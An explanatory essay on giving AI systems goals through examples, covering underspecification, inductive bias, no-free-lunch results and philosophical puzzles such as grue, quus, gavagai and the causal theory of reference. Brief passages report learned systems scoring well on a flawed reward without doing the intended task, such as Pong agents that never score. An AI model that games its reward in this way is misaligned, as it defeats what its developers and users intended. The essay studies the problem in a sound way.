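# Giving AI systems goals by example: what examples fix and what they leave open

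## What does it mean to give an AI system a goal by example?

An AI system's goal is whatever its developers want its behaviour to bring about, such as a clean table, a correct diagnosis, or a helpful and honest answer. Developers can describe the goal in words or computer code. They can also train the system on examples, such as recordings of someone doing the task well, photographs with the right labels, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Much of the training of today's AI systems, including chatbots, uses examples.

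A well-known weakness of examples is that any finite set of them fits more than one concept, and those concepts may classify the next case differently. Suppose a fruit-picking robot trains on strawberries, and every ripe one in its training set is red. It may learn ripeness or redness, and its owner will see no difference until the robot reaches a variety that stays white when ripe. Philosophers first encountered this problem before computers existed, as a problem about definitions.

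### Three ways to define a concept

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, a post about definitions in machine learning and AI safety, describes three kinds. An intensional definition states conditions, such as "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists every member, such as all the countries of the European Union by name. An ostensive definition points to instances and leaves the learner to generalise, which is how most children learn the word "dog".

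A definition that states conditions depends on other words, such as "unmarried", which need definitions of their own. Bertrand Russell concluded that this chain of definitions must end in words that people can define only by pointing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) quotes Russell's view but rejects it as a general picture of language, because nothing in the logic of defining by pointing requires it. A complete list of everything a word applies to would leave nothing open, but few concepts allow one. "Dog", for example, applies to dogs that nobody has met and dogs not yet born.

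Pointing can pick out those dogs without a list, but it depends on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who looks at a bush and says "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". There may be dozens of insects on the branch, but if the speaker can see only one, the name refers to that one, because the speaker's experience has already narrowed the options. A general word is harder to define by pointing. The creature on the branch is a beetle, an insect, an animal and a small green thing, and Ludwig Wittgenstein stressed that pointing does not settle which of these is meant. The same article says that ostensive definitions, which work by pointing, are currently understood only "at a rudimentary level".

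### Showing and telling

The ways of setting an AI system's goal divide similarly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which classifies the signals people give to learning systems, separates feedback about instances, which shows the goal, from feedback about features, which tells it. "This run was better than that one" is about two instances, while "The arm should never be that high" is about a feature and so also covers runs that nobody has watched.

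There are four common ways to give an AI system a goal by example. In a demonstration, a person does the task, and the system either copies the recorded actions or infers a goal that would explain them. With labelled cases, people label many inputs with the right answers, and training adjusts the system until its own answers match. In a preference comparison, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the system learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with such picks. Examples of success show the task already done, such as pictures of an open door, and the system learns to reach similar states. Developers of language models use several of these methods in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

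The oldest way to tell an AI system its goal is a hand-written reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or step by how good it is. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. An instruction is a sentence, such as "Do not go over the water", that the system has to translate into behaviour that complies. A model spec, also called a constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave and why. Staff can train the model towards it and test the model against it.

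In practice, developers combine descriptions with examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec pairs many of its principles with short sample answers, one that complies and one that does not. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer helps with the plan, while the other first lectures the user on ethics. Anthropic has its Claude models use Claude's constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, so a description is used to produce examples.

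*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) goes further and treats every form of showing and telling as the same kind of evidence. Whatever people do to guide a robot is a choice from a set of options, and the robot can infer which reward function would make that choice sensible. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. Even a hand-written reward function counts only as evidence of what its author wanted, because authors make mistakes.

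### Why developers turned to examples

Researchers turned to examples mainly because they could not write the reward functions they needed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with a robot that must learn to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to compute a score from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "scrambled" in those terms. A programmer can write a simpler function that roughly tracks the goal, but the robot may then earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted.

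Human values in general seem even harder to capture in a written rule. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Petersen (2020) points out in *Machines learning values* that philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in code. When a task is too complex to program, the usual remedy is to have the machine learn it. That worked for the board game Go, and Petersen thinks it is the best hope for values too.

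Demonstrations avoid the problem of writing a goal down, but only if somebody can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate how to move the many joints of a robot whose body is very unlike a human's. People can still recognise good movement, though, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that ability. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's attempts and marks the better clip in each pair. The method trains a neural network as a reward function that fits these judgements, assuming that people are more likely to prefer clips with higher total reward. Meanwhile, the system trains against the current version of that function and produces new clips to judge. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for that by hand.

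Different kinds of example also make up for each other's gaps. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both preferences and demonstrations to train a system on nine video games, without giving it the game scores. The system beat plain imitation in seven games and reached superhuman play in two.

Examples of success require even less of the person. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, note that users can supply them for tasks they have no idea how to perform, for instance by searching the internet for pictures of the finished job. The researchers wanted to define robot tasks by example, as was already routine in image recognition, where the designers of a car detector and an aeroplane detector may use identical training code and change only the pictures.

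Specifying a goal by example is convenient, but the specification leaves open anything the examples don't settle. In the 2017 experiments, when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward function captured only part of the true one. On the table-tennis game Pong, some systems learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

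### Counting the concepts that fit

In a toy example, a robot sorts blocks that each have three yes/no features: red, round and large. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of block. A concept here is a rule that assigns yes or no to each type, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts.

Now a trainer labels four types of block. Large and small blocks get a yes if they are both red and round, and a no if they are neither. This rules out every concept that doesn't match all four labels. It leaves 2^4 = 16 concepts, one for each way of labeling the four unlabeled types.

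These sixteen are the candidate concepts, and they include "red", "round", "red and round", "red or round" and "red, or else round and large". No trainer would have the last one in mind, but it fits the labels just as well.

A vote among the sixteen candidates would not help, because eight include any given unlabelled type and eight exclude it. Each further label halves the number of candidates, so the trainer must label all eight types to get down to one concept. By then the trainer has given a complete list, which is an extensional definition, instead of pointing to a few examples. The count also assumes that there are only three features. With a fourth, such as whether the block lay on the left side of the table, four labelled types would leave 2^12 = 4,096 candidates.

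In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use the general version, in which *n* yes/no features give 2^n types and 2^(2^n) concepts. Seven features give 128 types, and labeling half of them leaves 2^64 candidate concepts, about 20 billion billion. Photographs and sentences have vastly more than seven features, and labels cover far less than half of all possible sentences.

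Examples can narrow down a goal and still leave part of it open, as they do with labels. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person is shown one route over the rug and one around it, and prefers the one around. That answer rules out every reward function that rewards walking over the rug. But both routes end at the destination, so the comparison doesn't show whether getting there matters.

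Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when the examples fit several concepts that disagree about new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the term for a whole training procedure, which is underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are cases that developers set aside for testing, and they normally come from the same source as the training cases. If red and round always go together in that source, a system that learned "red" and one that learned "round" will both get every test case right.

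The two give different answers for a red cube. Such a case is out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases the system was trained on. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that ordinary training leaves out-of-distribution performance underspecified by definition, because training improves a score computed only from in-distribution cases. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* develops the point that a rule may separate members from non-members perfectly well in familiar surroundings and still be useless as a definition. Developers of commercial models acknowledge the problem too. OpenAI, for example, concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

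### What picks one candidate

Trained systems do give an answer on the red cube because of their inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one candidate concept to another that fits the examples equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any could not generalize from its examples. Mingard and colleagues confirmed this with their seven-feature problem. They took a learner that picks at random among all the concepts that fit 64 labelled types and tested it on the other 64, where it did no better than chance.

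Neural networks did much better when the target concept was simple, meaning roughly that the full string of 128 answers compresses well. They favour simple concepts even before training. The number of concepts grows as about 2^K, where K is the complexity, but the chance that a network with random internal settings expresses any particular one shrinks as about 2^−K, so the two effects cancel. Widening the spread of the random starting values weakened this preference and made the networks generalise worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, networks did badly with either spread. The bias therefore helps when the intended concept is simple by the network's standard, but experiments on strings of yes and no can't show whether "helpful" or "honest" is simple by that standard.

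Chance partly decides which concept a system learns from its examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only details that ought not to matter, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in training). The systems scored about the same on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. In such cases of underspecification, the data don't favour one candidate concept over another, so the training procedure may have no means of picking out a good concept even when one is available. Misleading data cause a different problem. The paper recounts an earlier case in which the training data favoured the wrong concept, and a skin-cancer detector came to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions.

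Sometimes the bias is an assumption the designers had to write in. Eysenbach and colleagues show that examples of success cannot by themselves determine how likely a state is to count as success. That depends on how often the state appears among the successes compared with how often the person visited it at all, and the examples contain only the successes. They imagine a person who tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, and a robot that mostly works near the floor. If the robot assumes that the person's habits match its own, it will conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, when they were only easier for the person to reach. The researchers propose instead to plan for the worst case over all the habits the person might have had, which is also an assumption, though a more cautious one.

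Suppose the trainer with the blocks meant "red". More labels would make that clear, if the trainer can think of the right blocks to show and has the time. A few examples may also be enough if red blocks share some real underlying nature that round ones lack, even if neither the trainer nor the robot knows what it is. Or the robot may pick out colour because it already sorts things that way, as people do. The trainer could also add "I mean the colour", which will help if the robot has the concept of colour and connects it to the right word. The choice of concept could therefore depend on the examples, the world, the learner or the added description, and philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have each emphasised a different one.

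## Why does pointing leave open what is meant?

Four well-known arguments from twentieth-century philosophy start from the fact that a teacher can show only a limited number of examples, but they reach different conclusions. A few more examples would clear up the ambiguity in Wittgenstein's case of a pencil, but no amount of pointing would clear it up in Quine's case of a rabbit. In Goodman's case of emeralds and Kripke's case of sums, one more example would decide between the possible meanings, but the learner has to answer before seeing it.

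### When more examples would help

Wittgenstein, in the *Blue Book*, imagined explaining the made-up word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". The learner could take "tove" to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "hard" or "one". *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) has a similar case, in which a teacher points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The definition is correct, but the learner may conclude that "two" is the name of this group of nuts.

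Further examples would separate these readings. If the teacher holds up a wooden ruler and says that it isn't tove, that rules out "wood", "hard" and "one". A glass marble that isn't tove rules out "round". Only "pencil" is left of the original five, although wider kinds such as "thing to write with" are still possible (philosophers of reference call the choice among such kinds the qua problem).

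The teacher could instead say "This number is called 'two'". That helps only a learner who already understands "number", and the words used to explain "number" may themselves need explaining. Wittgenstein still thought such definitions could work. "That is called 'sepia'" is a good explanation for someone who knows that the teacher is explaining a colour word. "This is the king" is useful to an experienced player looking at an unfamiliar chess set, but nearly useless to someone who doesn't know what a piece in a game is.

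Pointing more carefully can't replace this background. Wittgenstein asked his readers to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. People sometimes trace an outline with a finger when they mean the shape, but they don't have to, and an onlooker can still misunderstand the gesture. How a learner has understood a word shows later in what they do. The *Blue Book* describes a simple test in which someone is shown a banjo, told its name, and then asked to pick out a banjo from some other things. If they pick a guitar, they have taken "banjo" to mean any stringed instrument.

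Children learn words from people who point at things. Wittgenstein thought this works because the pointing comes with training, and that the same pointing with different training would have produced a different understanding. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, describes this as the view that language rests on custom, or on training in certain activities, and not on naming. Even the gesture works only if people react to it in the same way. *Philosophical Investigations* mentions a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Wittgenstein thought people eventually run out of reasons for going on in one way rather than another, and go on without them.

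This is a convincing account of human teaching. It explains why nobody has to consider and reject "one in number" before learning "pencil". But pointing works because teacher and pupil already react alike to many things. An artificial learner may not share those reactions, in which case its training has to supply them.

### When pointing cannot help

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Further observation can rule out many other translations. For example, the speaker can't have meant "Hand me my bow and arrows" while already holding them (course notes, *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*).

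"Gavagai" might apply to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, rather than to whole rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, so the speaker would say "gavagai" on exactly the same occasions. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and a part of it, so pointing to more rabbits would not show which of the three the word applies to.

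Quine considered whether the linguist could narrow down the meaning by asking about sameness and number. The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to favour whole rabbits over parts. But the linguist first has to translate "the same", and there is more than one way to do that. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman*, one translator renders a question as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and another renders it as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?", and a yes fits both. A translator can keep any of the readings by adjusting the translation of small words like "the same".

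Quine argued for indeterminacy, the view that there is no definite meaning for the linguist to find. The same course notes distinguish this from underdetermination, where speakers mean something definite but the evidence is too thin to show what.

Choosing among Quine's alternative meanings for "gavagai" makes no difference to someone who only wants a rabbit fetched. Anyone who goes out to fetch a gavagai comes back with a rabbit, and so also with a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine as claiming that the choice barely affects which sentences count as true. Quine could accept that it never changes what anyone does, since sameness of behaviour is his premise and his subject is what words refer to.

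The alternative readings can change what a system does unless the adjustments are complete. Suppose a system counts the way people do but has learned "gavagai" as "rabbit stage", with one stage to a day, and its owner asks for as many gavagais as possible. The system would count one rabbit kept for two days as two gavagais, the same as two rabbits kept for one day. Its owner would notice, and a trainer could have prevented the mistake with examples of counting in which one rabbit makes one gavagai however long it stays. So a difference between readings either shows up in some action, where an example could expose it, or never affects what the system does.

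### When the deciding example has not come yet

Nelson Goodman's example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* concerns predictions and uses a future time *t*, such as the start of 2030. A thing is grue if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A stone that has been blue for a million years is grue if a miner first digs it up in 2031.

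Every emerald examined so far is green. Each was examined before 2030, so each is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about every emerald not examined before 2030.

A rule such as "prefer the simpler concept" can't decide between "green" and "grue" until somebody has chosen the language in which to measure simplicity. In English, "grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date. But Goodman also defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green if nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" contrived, because they would have to define it as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

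Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he preferred the one whose terms people have used more in past predictions. People have often made predictions using "green" and hardly ever using "grue", so his rule chooses "green". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this proposal has attracted surprisingly little attention. It is a fair description of how people predict, but it's less clear why past use of a word should be a guide to the color of emeralds. A community that had always used "grue" would have been right just as often so far, and by Goodman's rule it should expect the emeralds of 2031 to be blue.

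Wittgenstein describes a similar case in arithmetic. A pupil learns to write a series by adding 2 and passes tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks the pupil to continue past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes this continues the series in the same way. Repeating the old examples won't help, because the pupil got all of those right.

In 1982 Saul Kripke turned such passages into a sceptical argument. Philosophers attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", since Kripke did not claim that Wittgenstein would have approved of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition of its central example, a function called quus:

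- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, every answer they have given fits both plus and quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, they should answer 125 if they have always meant plus by "+", and 5 if they have always meant quus. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is.

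A single sum with larger numbers would distinguish plus from quus, just as a single emerald examined after *t* would distinguish green from grue. More examples can rule out any particular rival in this way, but for any finite list of sums, there is another function that agrees with addition on the whole list and differs from it on other sums.

*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke drew analogies with Goodman and Quine. Up to this point, the argument is close to Goodman's. Kripke's sceptic goes further by granting the speaker a perfect memory and then asking what fact about them makes it true that they meant plus. Having a rule in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all, doesn't settle this, because the same question arises about the words in the rule. By "count" the speaker might have meant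 "quount", which differs from counting in some case they never met.

Another suggestion is that people mean addition by "plus" if they are disposed to give the sum when asked. But nobody lives long enough to add enormous numbers, so a person's dispositions also fit "skaddition", which matches addition for numbers small enough to add in a lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. Asking what the person would answer with a far bigger brain doesn't help much, since nobody knows, and Kripke suggested that they might go mad. The dispositional account also makes it hard to say that anyone is systematically mistaken, because a person who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 would count as working out some other function correctly.

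The solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that settles what a speaker means. On this view, people may say that someone means plus when that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Others have kept looking for such a fact. In Verheggen's volume, Henry Jackman defends the appeal to dispositions by considering a speaker's use of language as a whole instead of one word at a time. James Shaw argues in the same book that people mean addition because it is the most regular continuation of the sums they have done, which is close to an earlier reply by David Lewis. Verheggen judges that the issues are as unresolved after forty years as when Kripke raised them.

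### Counting the rivals

Almost all the concepts that fit a given set of examples are at least as odd as grue and quus. Machine-learning researchers have a family of results about this, called no-free-lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that can be proved just by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible cases with *k* possible answers to each, and a learner has seen the answers to *m* of them. Then *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit everything the learner has seen. For any unseen case, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those functions, or one in *k*, give any particular answer. The even split among the 16 candidate concepts for the blocks is the case where *n* is 8, *k* is 2 and *m* is 4.

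If every function is equally likely to be the right one, the examples a learner has seen don't help it predict unseen cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that for questions with two possible answers, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right on average over all possible problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues also give an example that resembles grue. A learner has to find a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around like a 19-hour clock. It has seen that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is that the function maps every number to itself, so 0 maps to 0. But the function *x* + (*x*−4)(*x*−8)(*x*−11) fits the examples just as well, and it maps 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three examples.

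Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small family of functions, because a large family will contain something that fits the data by accident. That advice doesn't decide between the two functions here, since each belongs to a family of 361. The second function's family looks rigged to match the data only to someone who already prefers the first. Appealing to simplicity runs into the difficulty that Goodman found with "green". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference among hypotheses amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some suitably chosen language.

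Testing on held-out data doesn't avoid the result either. If a scientist tries several learning methods and keeps the one that does best on such data, the scientist and this procedure together are just another learner, subject to the same theorem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that researchers' preference for such tests must correspond to a bias towards some targets over others.

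Past experience can't supply the first bias, which counts against entrenchment as an ultimate justification. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population is born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that give the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. A population that began with more of the simple functions would do better, and the researchers think real evolution began that way, because simple mechanisms form more easily.

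Learning from examples can still work. The 50% average comes from treating every possible target as equally likely, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* stresses that the practical relevance of this average depends on how well a learner's bias suits the problems it actually faces.

### What matters for a system that must act

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, two concepts differ only if some case fits one and not the other. Any photograph of a live rabbit fits both "contains a rabbit" and "contains an undetached rabbit part", so these are one concept for a system that sorts such photographs. A developer can therefore mostly ignore Quine's argument, though it may be right about reference.

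Much of Kripke's argument is remote from practice. Given 68 + 57, a calculator will print 125 or 5 whether or not philosophers ever find the fact that makes "+" mean plus. Yet its makers can call 5 an error only if they have a standard other than what the calculator would print. They have one for addition, but for "fair" or "helpful" the standard is presumably what the trainers meant, and the trainers may never have thought about anything like the case in question. Skaddition looks absurd because it differs from addition only for sums that no person will ever do. A machine can do sums that would take a person more than a lifetime, so the difference could show up in its answers. Similarly, a system could depart from what its trainers meant in work that is too long or complicated for any of them to judge.

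Goodman's argument matters most. Let *t* be the moment when a system's training ends. All its training examples come before *t* and all its work for users comes after, so no training example can separate the intended concept from one that matches it until *t*. The dividing line is less likely to be a date than a change that happens to come when the system goes into use, such as a new variety of strawberry that stays white when ripe. If the trainer thinks of white strawberries in time, a few labelled ones will settle the question, as the ruler and the marble did for "tove". If nobody thinks of a change, the system's bias determines which concept it applies.

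## Does a causal link to the examples fix what a concept refers to?

A robot that has seen only red strawberries can't learn from them that a white one may be ripe, but those examples might still fix the right concept. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words like "gold" and "tiger" apply to whatever shares the underlying nature of certain samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. If goals can work the same way, a trainer could point to some ripe strawberries and mean ripeness, including in white varieties, without being able to say what ripeness is.

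### How a sample gives a word its reference

Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it is about. According to the causal theory of reference, a word like "gold" gets its reference in three steps:

1. Someone names a sample. A person finds a yellow lump and says "let's call this kind of stuff 'gold'".
2. The word then covers everything with the same underlying nature as the sample. Chemists later identified this nature as having atomic number 79. So the word already applied to gold that nobody had mined, and it never applied to fool's gold.
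3. Other people borrow the word from those who already use it, and pass it on.

In Kripke's example of borrowing, someone who heard the physicist Richard Feynman's name in the marketplace can talk about Feynman, even after forgetting who mentioned him. But the borrower has to intend to use the name for the same person. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that Kripke and Keith Donnellan, who held a similar view, regarded their account as more of a picture than a theory.

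Before the 1970s, almost all philosophers thought that a word refers to whatever fits the description competent speakers associate with it. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, set out the arguments that changed many minds. One is that most people who use the name "Einstein" may know too little about him to give a description that fits nobody else, but they still refer to him. Another is that speakers can be wrong about the things they refer to. Kripke imagined discovering that tigers have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion had misled everyone. The animals would not fit the usual description, but they would still be tigers. Kripke was even inclined to say that if cats turned out to be demons, people would have learned that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats.

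In his best-known argument, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water in every way that ordinary speakers know about, but isn't H2O. Most philosophers of language have judged that this liquid is not water. If they are right, what "water" refers to depends partly on which liquid the speaker's community has been in contact with, and not only on what ordinary speakers know about water.

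If a causal link to the examples fixed what a concept refers to, it would be easier to set goals by example. Doctors who label scans for a cancer detector would not need to define cancer, and could even have some false beliefs about it. A few wrong labels might not matter either, since Kripke allowed for a little fool's gold among the original samples of gold. The detector's target would be cancer itself, and the doctors could later discover that they had mislabelled some scans.

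However, these arguments rely on philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases, and other people don't always share them. Devitt and Porter describe two experiments from 1996 on "cat" and other common words, in which only 58% and 76% of the answers fit the causal theory. Hoping that a better test would support the theory, they told people about medieval researchers who saw wildebeests, took them for scaly bulls with poisonous breath, and called them "catoblepas". They then asked people to write their own statements using the word. The answers again gave evidence for both descriptions and causal links. Devitt and Porter concluded that some words for natural kinds probably refer through descriptions and some through causal links, while others are ambiguous or mix the two. They also suspected that unfamiliar words and far-fetched stories had confused the participants, some of whom contradicted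 themselves.

### Which kind did the sample stand for?

Suppose someone points to an echidna, a spiny mammal, and names its kind. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny observed that the animal is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal, like the platypus), a mammal and a vertebrate. It shares an underlying nature with the members of each of these groups, so "whatever has the same nature as this" doesn't pick out one group. The qua problem, from the Latin word for "as", is to explain what makes it true that the speaker named the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal.

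Devitt and Sterelny accepted that people usually name the kind they have in mind, and wanted an explanation of how they do it. When someone gives an AI system a goal by example, it is less certain that the examples will pick out the intended kind. Suppose a ranger shows a drone several echidnas and tells it to guard animals of that kind. The kind could be echidnas, monotremes, which include platypuses, or mammals, which also include cows.

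Devitt and Sterelny's solution is a hybrid theory, in which the sample fixes what the concept refers to only in combination with a description. The speaker has to think of the echidna as, for example, an animal species. This rules out its spines, which are not a species, and mammals, which are many species. The description doesn't need to identify echidnas by itself, because the speaker's contact with the sample determines which species is meant. But it has to be more informative than "that thing", which would rule out nothing.

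Stanford and Kitcher's *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (2000) gives a more precise version. It associates a word with a range of samples, a range of foils (things not of the kind) and a list of properties that all the samples have. Each foil lacks at least one of these properties. The word refers to everything that has the inner constitution that helps to cause each listed property in each sample and is absent from all the foils. For gold, the properties might include being soft and ductile, and the inner constitution is atomic number 79. The ruler and the marble that were not "tove" served as foils. If the foils included a platypus, the ranger's drone could infer that the target is not monotremes in general.

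A hybrid theory also explains why some words refer to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance involved in burning. If the word meant only "whatever causes combustion", it would refer to oxygen, and the chemists would have been right that phlogiston exists. On the hybrid theory, the word refers to nothing because the description attached to it was false.

### The cost of adding a description

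Requiring a true description brings back the problem of error. If people introduced "cat" for "that animal species" and cats turned out to be demons, then under this requirement there would be no cats, which is the conclusion Kripke wanted to avoid. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, shares Kripke's inclination and quotes a similar point by Richard Miller. Medieval scholars were badly wrong about what magnets are, which was only possible if they were referring to magnets.

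Reinikainen's main objection is that hybrid theories lead to a regress. If "animal species" helped fix what "cat" refers to, then "animal species" must already have referred to something. If samples and a further description fixed that, the words in that description must already have referred to something too. It is hard to see how the first words could have referred to anything. Children also seem to learn specific words before general ones, such as "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle", which is the opposite of the order hybrid theories require. Reinikainen concedes that this is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how language began.

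The regress is a serious problem for a theory of how all reference starts, but a less serious one for a trainer whose system already uses "species" correctly, because that trainer can just add the word. The trainer still has to know that the system uses it correctly, which sceptics of the kind Kripke described would dispute. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, discusses Martin Kusch's example of someone who names a baby "Kripke" while thinking of him as an individual. A sceptic can reply that by "individual" the speaker meant "quindividual", which applies to something that is Kripke until 2006 and Putnam afterwards. Douglas answers that the word's history determines when other speakers will accept its use, and they would not accept this one. But its history before 2006 fits both readings, as old sums fit both plus and quus, so it's not clear how that history alone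 could rule out "quindividual".

*The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) takes the qua problem to suggest that the causal theory ultimately depends on unexplained intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about things. This disappoints philosophers who hoped to explain reference by causes alone, and some of them have tried to do without the description.

### Can causes choose the kind?

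Max Deutsch (2023) argues in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference Grounding?* that the qua problem is an illusion, because causes always work through some of their properties and not others. When hot acid cracks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. In the same way, when Adam meets a large animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", the animal causes him to speak because it is an elephant, not because it is loud or a mammal, so the word refers to elephants.

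In *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Papic (2024) replies that this doesn't single out one property. A common test of whether a property is causally relevant is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. If the acid had been cold, the beaker would not have cracked, so the heat passes, but so do the thickness of the glass and many other conditions. A crack can have many causes, but a word needs one reference, and too many properties pass the test in Adam's case. If the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the globe, he would not have named it, but "elephant" doesn't mean "thing of this size in this place".

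Calling one property "the cause" and the rest "background conditions" doesn't help either, because people draw that line differently depending on their interests. Adam's intentions also pass the test for being a cause, since he would have said nothing if he hadn't wanted to name something. Papic asks why the content of those intentions shouldn't then help to fix the reference. If it did, the theory would be a hybrid again.

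Papic's objection seems right, and there is another problem. A lifelike mechanical elephant would have led Adam to say the same words. By the same test, being an elephant may not be causally relevant to what he said, though looking like one certainly is. A system that learns from photographs is in Adam's position, since anything that produces the same image has the same effect on it.

Reinikainen proposes that the sample itself determines which kind a person names by pointing to it. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers, hunting and cuteness, but those traits don't explain why it is a cat. Reinikainen, using an idea from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau, calls a property super-explanatory if it explains the vast majority of a thing's other properties, especially the readily visible ones, and why they occur together. Being a mammal explains some of what a person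 sees in a cat, but being a cat explains much more. So, on this view, a person who points to a cat and names "that kind of thing" has named cats without needing a description.

People can still name a wider group by pointing, but only with more varied samples. If someone points to many different species and calls each an "animal", being an animal best explains the features those species share. Trainers can use this, because the variety of their examples helps determine how general the concept is.

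The same reasoning creates a problem with narrower groups. Suppose the only sample is a Siamese cat. Being Siamese explains its dark ears and blue eyes as well as its whiskers and hunting, so it explains more than being a cat does. If the speaker's word refers to cats rather than mammals because being a cat explains more, it should refer to Siamese cats rather than cats. Reinikainen could say that both properties explain the vast majority of what the speaker sees, but then there are two super-explanatory properties, and he leaves open what the word refers to in that case. He also admits that his theory doesn't show why the speaker named cats and not slices of cats' lives, and that it applies only to observable kinds such as elephants and gold.

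A more important limit for goals is that the examples may share no underlying nature. On Reinikainen's account, "witch" refers to nothing because the people accused of witchcraft shared no underlying nature that set them apart. "Clean table" may be more like "witch" than "cat" in this respect, because nothing hidden inside clean tables explains why they are clean. A robot that looked for their common nature would therefore not learn whether a vase of flowers counts as clutter.

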